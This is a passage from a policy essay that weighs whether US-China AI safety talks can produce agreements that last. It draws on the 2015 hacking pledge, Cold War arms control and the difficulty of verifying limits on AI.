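Elmgren and Koh see China's conduct in 2022 as a deliberate sign of displeasure. Slow decision-making could explain some of the earlier silence, because Chinese officials may not want to answer the phone until their leaders have agreed what to say. Elmgren and Koh recommend a technical line in regular use, which would help officials who are unsure what to say but would help much less if leaders had decided that silence was useful.

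### A pledge on hacking and a ban on nuclear tests

In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Friendly discussion had achieved little before then. The two countries had a working group on cyber issues, but China suspended it in 2014 when the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. The pledge came after the United States openly considered sanctions and Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate.

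In 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by groups based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption in it at the time, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. Other hackers may have become harder to detect. Pressure probably helped to produce the pledge but did not make it last. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word, and prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the Ministry of State Security.

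Soviet and American scientists talked for years before their governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences began bringing scientists from both sides together in 1957, and in 1958 an official meeting of experts in Geneva concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most nuclear tests. The governments still could not agree on a treaty until 1963. Less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline in June and signed the treaty in August.

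McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis gave leaders a visceral sense of responsibility. The timing supports him, since five years of expert contact had not produced a ban. But the experts had already worked out much of what a ban would have to detect, which was useful once the leaders wanted one. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes.

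The case for scientists' influence is stronger with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists spent much of the 1960s telling Soviet colleagues that such defences would encourage each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument in 1967, but his government accepted limits five years later. The scientists deserve only part of the credit, because the cost and doubtful performance of the defences also gave both governments reasons to limit them.

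In these cases, talks were most useful as preparation. Leaders used that preparation once a crisis, a threat or a change in costs gave them a reason to.

### What people conclude from Chinese openness

Optimists think Chinese willingness to talk makes substantial agreements feasible. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two governments to use their dialogue to consider the pace of frontier AI development. Graylin, making a more practical case to the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the two countries tell each other about weaknesses they find in banks and power grids before criminals exploit them. He also suggested that they agree on a list of dangerous genetic sequences that DNA-making machines would be set to block. He says nearly all of these machines come from the two countries, so an agreement between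 them could cover most of the supply.

The optimists' best historical argument is that large agreements grow out of small ones. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance started with narrow, practical measures. The comparison is encouraging for incident reports and biological safeguards, but less so for limits on frontier models, because a country could gain a great deal by building a more powerful model than its rival, whereas it gains no advantage when its airliners crash.

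MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, expect much less. They want government technical experts to compare ways of testing AI models and reducing risk, without bargaining or aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. They cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example to follow. They say that each government had decided on the policy for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

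This approach avoids the problem of trust because each government does only what it would have done alone. For the same reason, its main weakness is that it cannot deal with risks that come from competition itself. A company that would lose customers by delaying a dangerous model may delay only if its foreign competitors have to do the same, and separate action cannot assure it that they will.

McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, makes the strongest case that Chinese openness is mainly tactical. He argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get American technology, and worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI. As long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisals for cheating, he writes, an effective agreement "is unattainable". He would limit talks to safety while tightening export controls,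 to widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects China would then accept modest limits to restrain American AI.

McGuire wrote before the May summit, and later events only partly support him. China kept talking in the autumn while the United States tightened its chip controls, which counts against the idea that China talks about AI only to get chips. But, as McGuire predicted, China has accepted nothing that would slow its companies. His remedy is also risky. If China feared a decisive American advantage, it might agree to limits, but it might also develop AI more recklessly or try to stop the United States by force. Patell and Guest discuss both dangers.

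Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat" while American law makes American companies comply, and because slowing everyone down helps the country that is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

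The two sceptical accounts conflict. McGuire says China views arms control with extreme scepticism and has long refused substantive agreements with the United States. A government that planned to sign agreements and ignore them would have little reason to refuse. China's reluctance is easier to explain if its leaders think an agreement would restrict them, either because they would comply or because the United States would catch them if they did not. On this evidence, McGuire's account is more convincing.

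Both governments can also use talks to avoid acting. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes the hawks' concern that long negotiations preserve the status quo, which China probably wants in some areas. It adds that either side may want something to put in a summit statement, a reputation for responsibility or a way to delay binding rules. So far, the September agreement fits all of these motives.

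### Cooperation without trust

Rivals can keep an agreement for selfish reasons. Suppose, again for illustration, that a government would gain 10 points by secretly breaking an agreement and lose 40 if the other side found out and retaliated. The government gains from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 25 per cent. Inspectors who would probably catch a violation can therefore protect an agreement between governments that dislike and suspect each other. If the gain from cheating were 100 points, the government would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

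Shared interests make agreements easier to keep by reducing the gain from breaking them. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the proposed AI alert system requires only that both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust. A government would gain little by ignoring a warning about terrorists. An agreement limiting how powerful a model can be would need much stronger verification, because a government could gain a lot by secretly training a model that exceeded the limit.

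The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking but signing nothing binding, because cheating would be too hard to detect. It cites Japan's withdrawal from the Washington naval treaty system in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty limits. It also cites the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons.

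The biological example is more worrying for AI, because the convention had no inspection system and the other countries could not see the violation. R Street argues that AI has nothing countable that corresponds to a battleship's tonnage. Dodge and Hochberg add that the same model can write a legal brief and design a phishing attack, so inspectors cannot classify it as a weapon. They note that an AI model largely wrote that part of their article.

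These objections are strong against agreements on how people use a model, but weaker against limits on very large training runs, because inspectors could look for the huge numbers of specialised chips and the large supply of electricity those runs need. Inspectors might still miss a run spread across many sites. Better methods could also let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer chips, so an agreement based on computing power would need frequent revision.

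Patell and Guest identify two further problems with promises about AI. First, power can shift. A government that keeps its word today might break it after building a system that lets it dominate its rivals, because it would then gain far more from cheating. Second, intentions can change when leaders are replaced or change their minds, so a costly act by Xi or Trump in 2026 is weaker evidence of what either country would do in 2030.

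### Whether Washington would keep its word

Patell and Guest were writing about American promises, which Chinese leaders have their own reasons to doubt. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the main achievements of Cold War arms control. It also suspended military contacts with China after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, so each country has cut off talks to punish the other.

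Any agreement depends on both governments, so Americans who ask only whether China is sincere overlook whether their own government would comply. If China had a 56 per cent chance of keeping an agreement and the United States had a 70 per cent chance, and the two were independent, the chance that both would keep it would be only 39 per cent. In practice, each would be more likely to comply if it expected the other to.

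Americans also have tactical reasons to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who says dialogue helps Washington see where China is succeeding and failing in AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read this could conclude that American openness was a way to collect intelligence. Beijing would view McGuire's plan to combine talks with maximum pressure no more favorably.

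American politicians disagree about whether to talk to China. Semafor reported that Senator James Lankford, a Republican, favoured a dialogue that could lead to an international agreement, while Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the next president could abandon a less formal agreement.

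Even a president who wanted to carry out an agreement would need an agency to do it. Asia Society's analysts list nine American agencies and offices with some part in governing frontier AI, and find that none clearly controls testing, release decisions or talks with China on reducing risks. China has a similar problem, since its regulators have authority over companies but lack the specialists to evaluate frontier models.

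Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance could help. Chinese leaders may not be sure that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States would get it first, or that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. The less certain they are of these things, the less the United States has to do to persuade them to tolerate American progress in AI.
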